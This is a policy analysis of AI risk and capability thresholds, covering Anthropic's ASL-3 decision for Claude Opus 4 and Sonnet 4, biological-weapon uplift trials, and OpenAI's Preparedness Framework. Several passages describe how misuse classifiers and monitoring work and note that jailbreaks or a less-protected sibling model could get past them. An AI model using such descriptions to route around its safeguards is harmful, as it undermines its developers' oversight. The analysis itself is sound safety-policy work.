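A developer can't test a model for a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe, but it can test what the model is able to do. Koessler and colleagues recommend connecting the two in three steps:

1. Choose a risk threshold, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm.
2. Build risk models, which trace the paths from a capability to the harm.
3. Use them to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without further safeguards.

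That level becomes the capability threshold. The same risk models can show which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

The first step includes choosing which accidents a threshold covers and over what period, and these choices affect all the other steps. A threshold that covers fewer kinds of accident should be lower, because those accidents make up a smaller part of the total risk. US regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a single one of 1 in 10,000 for all three. An AI company with separate thresholds for biology, cyber operations and AI research would likewise have to divide the total risk it tolerates among them. For the period, Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit the business cycle, but they point out that a biological weapon could take several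 years to develop and would then be left out.

The illustrative tripwire in the Carnegie Endowment primer, a more than 10 percent chance that a non-expert succeeds in producing and releasing a weapon, can be used to try out the method. The simplest possible risk model has two factors:

annual risk = serious attempts per year × chance that each attempt succeeds

A serious attempt here means that someone who fits the primer's description tries to make and release the weapon with the model's full help. This calculation assumes that the model gives this person a 9 percent chance of success, just below the tripwire, and ignores the chance that the person would have succeeded anyway. To keep the annual risk at or below 1 in 10,000, serious attempts must happen no more than 0.0001 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.0011 times a year, or about once every 900 years.

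| Serious attempts worldwide | Annual risk from the 9 percent model | Highest chance of success that keeps risk to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 9 in 100 | 0.01% |
| One every 10 years | 9 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One every 100 years | 9 in 10,000 | 1% |
| One every 900 years | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |

The model's closeness to the threshold contributes little to this result. At exactly 10 percent, the limit would be one attempt every 1,000 years, which is hardly different. A 10 percent threshold is far too high for this tolerance unless attempts are extremely rare. If one attempt came every ten years, the threshold would have to be 0.1 percent, a hundred times lower. A modest safety buffer, such as acting at 5 percent, would only halve the risk.

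Allowing for a small non-AI baseline makes little difference. If the same person had a 2 percent chance without the model, the model would add 7 percentage points, and attempts could come once every 700 years. Baseline safeguards could matter more. If refusals and monitoring stopped nine out of ten would-be attackers from getting the model's help, attempts could come once every 90 years. If jailbreaks are easy, as they were when the primer came out in 2024, the figure stays closer to 900 years.

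The primer doesn't estimate how often people make such attempts. It notes that terrorists have tried to make chemical and biological weapons before, but that few people have the necessary expertise and even fewer of them would want to use it. An AI adviser removes the shortage of expertise. It could also prompt more people to try, so a developer can't assume that releasing the model would leave the number of attempts unchanged. The 10 percent figure was only an illustration, and the primer didn't specify the size of the catastrophe. But if a developer adopted that threshold for a weapon that could kill thousands, it would probably be implicitly tolerating a risk well above 1 in 10,000 a year.

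A lower threshold would be harder to test. If 30 volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task with the model's help and all fail, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 10 percent. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1 percent, they would need to see 3,000 volunteers all fail. No developer is likely to run a laboratory trial of that size, so the evidence would have to come from easier tests. This is a reason to act on early signs of capability, because direct measurement becomes impractical at levels of risk far above what is acceptable.

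### Where the derivation fails

The number of attempts is the weakest part of the calculation and the hardest for a developer to estimate. Neither developers nor governments can work out the risk alone. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about malicious actors and the weak points in society's defences.

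Estimates would be unreliable even with all the information in one place. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts have to rely on models and expert judgement, which are both poor guides to rare, very damaging events. A risk model also leaves out any path to harm that nobody has thought of, which makes the estimate too low and therefore the capability threshold too high.

Companies also have a reason to prefer low estimates. In the example, a company that wanted to keep its 10 percent threshold could assume one attempt every 1,000 years instead of one every 10 years, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the assumption wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, such as acquiring the materials and releasing the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily control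 the overall estimate.

Because of these problems, the paper recommends that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, either because the capability has substantial benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. Distrusting the estimate is sensible when estimates are this poor, but keeping the threshold because of the benefits is harder to accept. One of the paper's main arguments for risk thresholds is that companies would otherwise decide what is acceptable after seeing the results, and a company that can cite the benefits afterwards can still do that.

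### What experts forecast

For its 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how particular abilities of large language models, and various mitigations, would change that risk.

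The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. If language models gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median rose to 1.5 percent. The increase is 1.2 percentage points, or about 1 in 80 a year. Safeguards would have to prevent more than 99 percent of it to bring it down to 1 in 10,000, and all but about 1 part in 12,000 to bring it down to 1 in a million, the proportional tolerance for events that kill 100,000.

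These forecasts are for the world as a whole, so one company's model would account for only part of the increase. They are also opinions about events with almost no precedent. But the increase is more than a hundred times the most permissive limit, so it would still exceed that limit even if the experts had overestimated it tenfold.

The forecasts also give a rough check on the 9 percent example. If a model that gave each attacker a 9 percent chance accounted for the whole 1.2-point increase, there would be about one serious attempt every seven or eight years. The experts weren't asked about such a model, and the true rate of attempts could be several times higher or lower. This estimated rate would have to be about 120 times too high for the 9 percent model to fall within a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

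A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives a reason to expect risk to rise more slowly than in the example. It compared forecasts with the results of a randomized trial of language models in the laboratory. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that this likelihood would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The two-factor calculation would give a fivefold rise if the number of attempts stayed the same and the chance of success rose as much as laboratory skill. The forecasters' answer makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. Even so, doubling a baseline of 0.3 percent adds 0.3 percentage points, which is 30 times the most permissive limit.

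The same study found that generalist "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted the trial's results better than the biosecurity and virology experts. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the expert median of 1.5 percent. It doesn't show that superforecasters are also better at predicting epidemics, which is a different task from predicting how well novices do in a laboratory.

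### No company states a measurable tolerance

Critics asked for estimates like these soon after the first policies appeared. One complained that the policies used words such as "unlikely" without saying whether this meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. If something "unlikely" happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. He also questioned a proposed threshold at which AI would let most people with a life sciences degree develop a biological weapon about as well as a specialist. He asked whether it would be fine if only 10 percent of them could, a question that can't be answered without a stated risk tolerance.

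The critic had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and he reported answers from above 1 percent up to 5 percent. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence, and the answers probably reflect his choice of people more than the actual risk from ASL-3. His better idea was to have an independent panel estimate the annual chances of theft, accident and misuse for an ASL-3 system, and publish its method and results.

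A commenter agreed that the policies were insufficient, but thought that making them law now would make it easier to get better rules later. The two disagreed partly because the critic expected heightened risk too soon for regulators to revise a weak rule, while the commenter expected more chances to revise it as AI became more important to the economy.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writing in a personal capacity, made a broader version of the complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that no company stated how much residual risk it would accept or set out a plan for estimating it. They wanted each company to publish an estimate of the total risk it causes, how reliable its safeguards are, how often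 its tests might miss a danger, how much risk it is willing to leave in place, and how it arrived at each figure.

Collman and colleagues pay particular attention to the risks that companies leave out of their commitments. Anthropic, for example, had said that it didn't yet understand AI persuasion well enough to include it. They reply that a company could justify the omission by showing that the risk of catastrophe from persuasion is below some stated percentage, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the risk. This is a fair point about tolerance in general, because a limit on total risk has to cover dangers that have no threshold of their own, and so no test result for a model to stay below.

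Collman and colleagues anticipate the objection that critics would call the published numbers wrong. They reply that letting people argue about the numbers is part of the purpose. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI, and they expect an honest estimate to show that scaling is reckless. Readers who don't share that view can still accept the argument for publishing estimates, and even those who think the risk is tiny should want the numbers in public.

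Companies had done little of this by December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Almost all the others scored below 10.

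Several companies did describe the harm they want to prevent. xAI's figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But none of the twelve companies gave the probability of such harm that it would accept. Defining severity without a probability doesn't limit risk, because a company could accept a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 10 million chance of killing thousands of people and still match OpenAI's definition.

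The companies' safeguards lacked measurable targets. Stelling and colleagues looked for figures such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent, and no company scored more than 10 percent on this criterion. Without such a figure, outsiders can't work out the residual risk even if they know the inherent risk at a threshold. The researchers also found no company that justified in advance why its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk within its tolerance.

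Their method has limits, which they acknowledge. They scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company would get no credit for careful private estimates. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a tolerance that was far too high. Campos is one of the paper's six authors. All six did the work at SaferAI, which had already criticized Anthropic's 2024 policy, and this may have influenced which criteria they chose. Any such influence matters less for the finding on tolerance, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

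In the companies' defence, Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping", and warns that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Koessler and colleagues add a technical reason for relying on capability thresholds: the results of model evaluations are much less uncertain than estimates of risk.

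These are good reasons not to let a single risk estimate decide whether a company may release a model, but weaker reasons for stating no tolerance at all. A company can say that it would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths a year without knowing how likely its model is to cause them. Showing that the model stays within that limit is harder, but outsiders could follow the company's progress if they knew the limit.

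A company might still hesitate to choose the number by itself, since most of the people who bear the risk have no say in its decisions. IAPS wanted a government body or an industry association to set standard thresholds eventually, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice. In the meantime, companies could ask outsiders how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues rated companies on whether they seek such advice and gave all of them zero except Google DeepMind, which got 10 percent for mentioning that it draws on research and information shared through industry forums.

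## Two Claude 4 models on either side of a safeguard level, May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it had not stated what probability of catastrophe it would accept. But it gave the two models different safeguards and published many of the test results behind that choice, so the pair shows how much two models on either side of a threshold can differ.

Anthropic gave Opus 4, the more capable model, ASL-3 protections and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Its *System Card* (2025) for the two models says only that the company could not rule this out.

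A model reached the CBRN weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic assumed that these people had funding and up to a year, but no initial expertise. It compared what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The policy didn't quantify "significantly", but Anthropic gave numbers for one of its tests.

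### The weapons-planning trial

Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards that could use extended reasoning and research tools. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

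Such trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed one for Anthropic and none for six other developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). But Ho and Berg mention an earlier text-based trial of Meta's Llama 3.

Anthropic measured uplift by dividing the average score of the group with the model by the average score of the control group. It judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. For these two thresholds, the table shows the average score a group would have needed against a control average of 25 percent.

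| Group or line | Average score | Uplift | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 25% ± 13 | 1 | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (previous round, updated rubric) | not comparable | 1.53 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | ASL-3 |
| Highest "acceptable" uplift | 70% | 2.8 | |
| "Significant additional risk" | 125% | 5 | |

Both Claude 4 models scored below 2.8, so on this test alone Anthropic could have released both under ASL-2. It decided that Opus 4's result was too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3. That was sensible, because Opus 4 would have scored exactly 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5 percent, and in a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower is enough to make that difference.

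Ho and Berg point out that the upper line, five times a baseline of 25 percent, is 125 percent, and that Anthropic didn't say whether scores could go that high. Anthropic's alternative test, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would require a score of 105 percent if it means a difference of 80 percentage points between the groups. If scores can't exceed 100 percent, no model could have reached either mark, and the highest possible uplift was 4. The trial could then help to clear a model, but not show that one was clearly too dangerous.

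### Two levels of protection for a twofold difference

In Anthropic's measurements, Opus 4, which had the ASL-3 safeguards, raised the average score by 38 points. Sonnet 4, which had only the baseline safeguards, raised it by 17 points, about 45 percent of Opus 4's uplift.

If the risk a model adds is proportional to its added score, Opus 4 has 2.2 times the inherent risk of Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4 becomes the more dangerous release if Opus 4's extra safeguards cut risk by more than that factor. If risk rises with the square of the added score, the safeguards would have to cut it by a factor of more than about five. With the hundredfold reduction from the earlier worked example, Sonnet 4 would be more dangerous unless risk rose with nearly the sixth power of the added score.

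Risk may well rise steeply, because one fatal mistake can ruin an otherwise good plan. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who spent three days questioning the models, thought Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Several outside testers also said Opus 4 performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. If they are right, the difference in danger between the two models was larger than the difference in their scores.

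The 21-point difference between the two models could easily be chance if the margins in the table are standard errors, but it is probably real if they describe the spread between participants. Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the released version, so the released version may have been closer to Opus 4 than the table shows.

If the classifiers on Opus 4 blocked an attacker, the attacker could ask Sonnet 4 instead, so extra protection on Opus 4 could not bring the risk from Anthropic's models as a group below the risk that Sonnet 4 posed.

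### What Opus 4 received

Sonnet 4 kept only the ASL-2 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what the company added for Opus 4:

- classifiers that read prompts and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons
- slower monitoring after the fact, using classifiers that Anthropic described as more powerful
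- a bounty for universal jailbreaks that get past the new classifiers
- outside firms that watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks
- a procedure for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks of a new jailbreak
- vetting for organizations that need an exemption from the classifiers
- more than 100 new security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights

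Some of the security controls, such as a block on unapproved software on employees' devices, apply across the company, so they probably protected Sonnet 4's weights too, although ASL-2 didn't require them. The two models differed most clearly in their protections against misuse, above all the classifiers.

The ASL-3 safeguards made almost no difference on simple requests. Anthropic sent each model tens of thousands of plainly harmful prompts on many subjects. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.4 percent of them without the safeguards and 98.8 percent with them, while Sonnet 4 responded harmlessly to 99.0 percent. But when Anthropic reran the biology prompts, the classifiers blocked every harmful answer. The classifiers matter most against people who use jailbreaks. Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found fixes for them.

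Karnofsky's case for waiting, which rests on the burden of strong safeguards, is weaker for Sonnet 4 than for an isolated model because Anthropic had already built the classifiers. It had also run them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet during a trial version of the bounty, so it could presumably have run them on Sonnet 4. Doing so would have taken what Anthropic called moderate extra computing and blocked some legitimate questions by mistake. Those drawbacks recur with every request, so leaving the classifiers off may still have been reasonable. But running them would have been a far smaller burden than developing them.

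In the same month, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by the employees best placed to steal a model. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025 it also excluded every other insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

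Anthropic's reason was that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to make that possible. It also thought that too few employees could steal a model to change the risk much. This is plausible as a claim about likelihood, but a thief could post the weights online for everyone to use. In its account of ASL-3, Anthropic warns that stolen weights would allow the long, unmonitored conversations central to its threat model. Weaker security also raises the peak risk below the next threshold.

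### Doubt as a trigger

Under the 2024 rule that Anthropic restated in its announcement, the company could protect Opus 4 without proving that the model was dangerous, because it had not yet shown the model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic anticipates a substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still can't rule out the risk.

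This works as a safety buffer, and the less precise a developer's tests are, the wider it has to be. With precise tests, a developer could let a model come close to the threshold before acting. The rule also lets the company add protection without first announcing that a model is dangerous. Anthropic kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that those safeguards were enough.

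The trial gives a rough idea of the buffer's size. Anthropic cleared a model with an uplift of 1.70 and declined to clear one with 2.53, so the effective trigger lay somewhere between them. If the real threshold is an uplift of 5, and risk is proportional to the uplift above 1, a model just below the trigger carried 18 to 38 percent of the risk at the threshold. On those assumptions, the rule cut the peak risk below ASL-3 by a factor of 2.6 to 5.7. That is comparable to the sixfold margin in effective compute that Anthropic had abandoned, but nobody had fixed the buffer beforehand, and Anthropic could draw the line elsewhere for the next model.

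Other tests show how much the rule depends on judgement. For two long virology tasks, which a model had to complete by itself using software tools, Anthropic set one score threshold for ruling ASL-3 out and a higher one for ruling it in. A score between the two would require more evaluation.

| Test | Line for ruling ASL-3 out | Line for ruling it in | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | below 0.50 | above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
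| Virology task 2 | below 0.50 | above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.72 |

Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks. Anthropic correctly reported that it remained below the line for ruling ASL-3 in, but the policy's criterion was whether the company could rule ASL-3 out, which it could not do on these tasks alone. In the activation report, Anthropic went further and said that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.635 on a test with a line at 0.80.

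The decision is easier to defend when all the evidence is considered together. The weapons-planning trial and the interviews with specialists counted as further evaluation, and both pointed to a modest improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the 27 that would have concerned Anthropic. But Opus 4 also beat them on 17, so the test didn't distinguish the two models, and Anthropic considered the test's scoring unreliable. Anthropic planned further tests of Sonnet 4 after release and said it did not expect them to change the outcome.

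Some tests were no longer useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities. On a set of virology questions with images, the threshold was 22.1 percent, the average score of expert virologists, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it under ASL-2. Anthropic treated the test as saturated, meaning that models score too well for it to distinguish the dangerous ones. A strict company would then find it harder to clear each new model, while a lenient one could set the result aside and rely on tests that still gave low scores.

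Anthropic protected Opus 4 partly because of test results and partly because of an earlier plan. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to apply stronger protections to its "next, most advanced model" even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory, and to start learning from their use. The plan covered only the most advanced model, so a less capable one released at the same time would get the protections only if its own test results showed a need for them.

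### The criticism of the biological tests

All of this assumes that the tests measure real danger. Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, examined the biological tests of eight AI developers in June 2025 and doubted that the tests offered strong evidence either way. By then, models outscored human experts on most of the public benchmarks, but Ho and Berg argue that a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out most of what makes real laboratory work hard.

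With the unpublished tests, outsiders couldn't see Deloitte's rubric or the reasoning behind the figures 2.8 and 5, so they had to trust Anthropic's interpretation. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is necessary to avoid helping attackers, but think companies also withhold harmless details, such as the highest possible score. They add that companies have an incentive to test too little, and that outside testers might deserve more trust. They still credit Anthropic with publishing more than the other developers.

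A deeper objection from sceptics of AI-enabled weapons is that making a virus takes skill that people learn by doing, and a well-equipped laboratory that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A test based on written plans doesn't measure whether someone has either. If these are the real obstacles, an uplift of 2.53 in written plans may add very little risk, and the gap risk from Sonnet 4 may be close to zero.

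Ho and Berg note in response that expert virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Anthropic agreed that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks, but kept a similar uplift threshold for them as a precaution, because the same threshold triggers safeguards sooner if people gain more on paper than they would in a laboratory. Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests had left it plausible that Opus 4 was dangerous, though they hadn't shown that it was.

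That conclusion supports the decision about Opus 4 but makes the one about Sonnet 4 harder to justify. If the tests are too crude to establish what a score means, they cannot show that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they brought 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with safety classifiers switched off.

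The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff judging the samples didn't know which group each came from.

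Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In DNA assembly, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

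So few people finished that the main comparison provides little evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. From the same model, they estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent.

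This partly supports the sceptics, since the models had outscored experts on biology benchmarks but helped novices only modestly. However, more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on hands-on technique. DNA assembly was much harder than expected, and because it depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, a better model could remove that obstacle.

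The upper end of the interval, 2.6, is the most useful result for judging the gap risk at ASL-2. Participants could use any model they liked, including Opus 4, so Sonnet 4 alone would probably not have helped them more than the whole set did. An uplift far above 2.6 on a typical task therefore looks unlikely for novices using Sonnet 4 as these participants did. This gives some support to Anthropic's decision, nine months after it was made. It doesn't show that 2.8 was the right threshold, because Anthropic's figure is a ratio of scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues compared success rates at physical tasks.

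The trial showed no sign that small gains multiply over a long project. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The same statistical model estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. But nine people completed the sequence in total, so this is weak evidence that gains don't multiply.

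The trial can't show how risk differed between the ASL-2 and ASL-3 models. Participants switched freely between models from three companies, so nobody can attribute a result to Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. The classifiers were off, so the trial didn't test how well they work. A trial of gap risk would need a separate group for each model, with the safeguards that model had at release.

Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which probably made the tasks easier than a real attempt. But participants had 156 hours, while Anthropic's threshold assumes up to a year, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so the trial may understate how much AI could help. A determined attacker might try harder and prompt better, although in this trial the heavier users of AI were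 no more successful at growing cells. Newer models may also help more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was among the funders, and staff from several AI companies helped with design and operations. The researchers registered the trial in advance and blinded the judges, which reduces the concern about bias.

Even a precise uplift figure would leave the size of the gap risk unknown, because uplift only multiplies the existing risk. Suppose novices without AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a biological catastrophe, and the number of attempts stayed the same. An uplift of 1.42 across the whole attempt would add about 1 in 24,000 a year, and an uplift of 2.62 would add about 1 in 6,200, which is above the most permissive limit that IAPS found in other industries. If the starting risk were 1 in a million, both additions would be a hundred times smaller. Anthropic's line at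 2.8 is the same in both cases, so the tolerance it implies depends on a starting risk that neither trial measured.

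## OpenAI's models below its High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own. The framework had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic set a model's safety level by what the model could do with its refusals removed, whereas OpenAI scored each model both before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the second score was "medium" or below, and could continue developing one only if that score was "high" or below.

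OpenAI would release a model only if its residual risk, the risk remaining after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. A model with high inherent risk could still be released if safeguards lowered its score to "medium". OpenAI (2025) restated this rule in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, and listed refusals, usage monitoring and enforcement of its usage policies among the safeguards that could lower the score.

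OpenAI measured the second score by rerunning the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, an approach it later called flawed. A model that refuses every dangerous question scores zero, even if a common jailbreak would get it to answer them all.

### What High and Critical trigger

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four levels with two. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High if its capabilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI now assigns the level by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses.

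| Area | High | What High requires | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before external release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and executes new kinds of attack |
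| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Stronger security | Fully automates AI research |

(Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, without any malicious user.)

Models at the Critical level also require safeguards during development. OpenAI hadn't decided what these should be, so it promised to halt further development of any model at that level until it had.

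For its High level, OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised stronger requirements for what those words mean in practice, but it attached no probability to them. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", and the board can reverse it. These people therefore set OpenAI's risk tolerance case by case.

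*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new framework isn't much of a commitment. It describes the cyber thresholds as the most worrying part, because only cyber triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI did list a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for a model at High in any area, but did not require one.

The High threshold for self-improvement adds very little protection for a model that has already reached High in another category. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and biology, but found none of them High in self-improvement. If one had crossed that threshold, the table would have required only the stronger security that model already had, so on the sawtooth, the risk from self-improvement would have kept climbing with no drop at High.

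### What applies below High

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a model, with pass marks set in advance. A model that reaches them may have reached a capability threshold. If it scores below them, the advisory group may conclude that it hasn't reached the High level and "recommend no further action". Modified copies of a cleared model normally need no extra safeguards either, unless there is reason to think they have become much more capable.

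A model below High still has ordinary safeguards, since OpenAI also guards against less severe harms. But the company doesn't have to show that these safeguards would stop a determined attacker. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI promises to start work on the safeguards for the next level before it formally decides the model's level. This makes those safeguards less likely to be late, but OpenAI can still release a model just below the threshold without them.

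OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it takes this into account. Relying on a lower bound calls for a safety buffer, but OpenAI gives no figure for one.

OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is a fair description, since a model rated medium needed no more safeguards than one rated low. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defends the old levels as a scale for comparing models. The scale also let outsiders ask how dangerous "medium" was. Dropping the medium label removed a public sign that a model had moved part of the way towards High, though it did not by itself make any model more dangerous. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a lower tier.

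### Biology in the spring of 2025

When OpenAI published the new framework in April 2025, it made an inability argument for all its existing models. Its tests had shown that even the most advanced ones, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. It also wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create such risks.

By June, OpenAI's models were approaching High in biology. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company responded by outlining how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests, consulting outside experts and adding security controls. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High. The framework then required stronger security and safeguards against every plausible known way of misusing the model for a biological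 attack. The advisory group also had to judge these measures sufficient before release.

About three months passed between the inability argument and OpenAI's first High model. In the earlier worked example, inherent risk grows tenfold a year, so a model three months short of a threshold carries 56 percent of the risk at the threshold. Nobody knows the real rate for biological weapons, but unless risk rises very suddenly near High, OpenAI's models that spring carried a substantial part of the risk that the company would soon consider too high for ordinary safeguards.

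OpenAI's biology threshold is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, while Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline. Help that people could already get from AI in 2023 therefore counts towards OpenAI's threshold, so a model should reach it slightly sooner, all else being equal.

### Cyber capability below High and within it

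The measured cybersecurity capability of OpenAI's models rose a long way before any of them reached High. Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models* reported OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

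The failure rate on practice exercises fell from 73 to 24 percent in three months, and OpenAI's framework required nothing new. These exercises are easier than attacks on defended companies, so the danger may have grown much less than the scores. OpenAI also did more than the framework required. By the end of this period, it had described stricter access controls, monitoring, training models to refuse harmful requests, and outside testing, and had warned that its next models might reach High.

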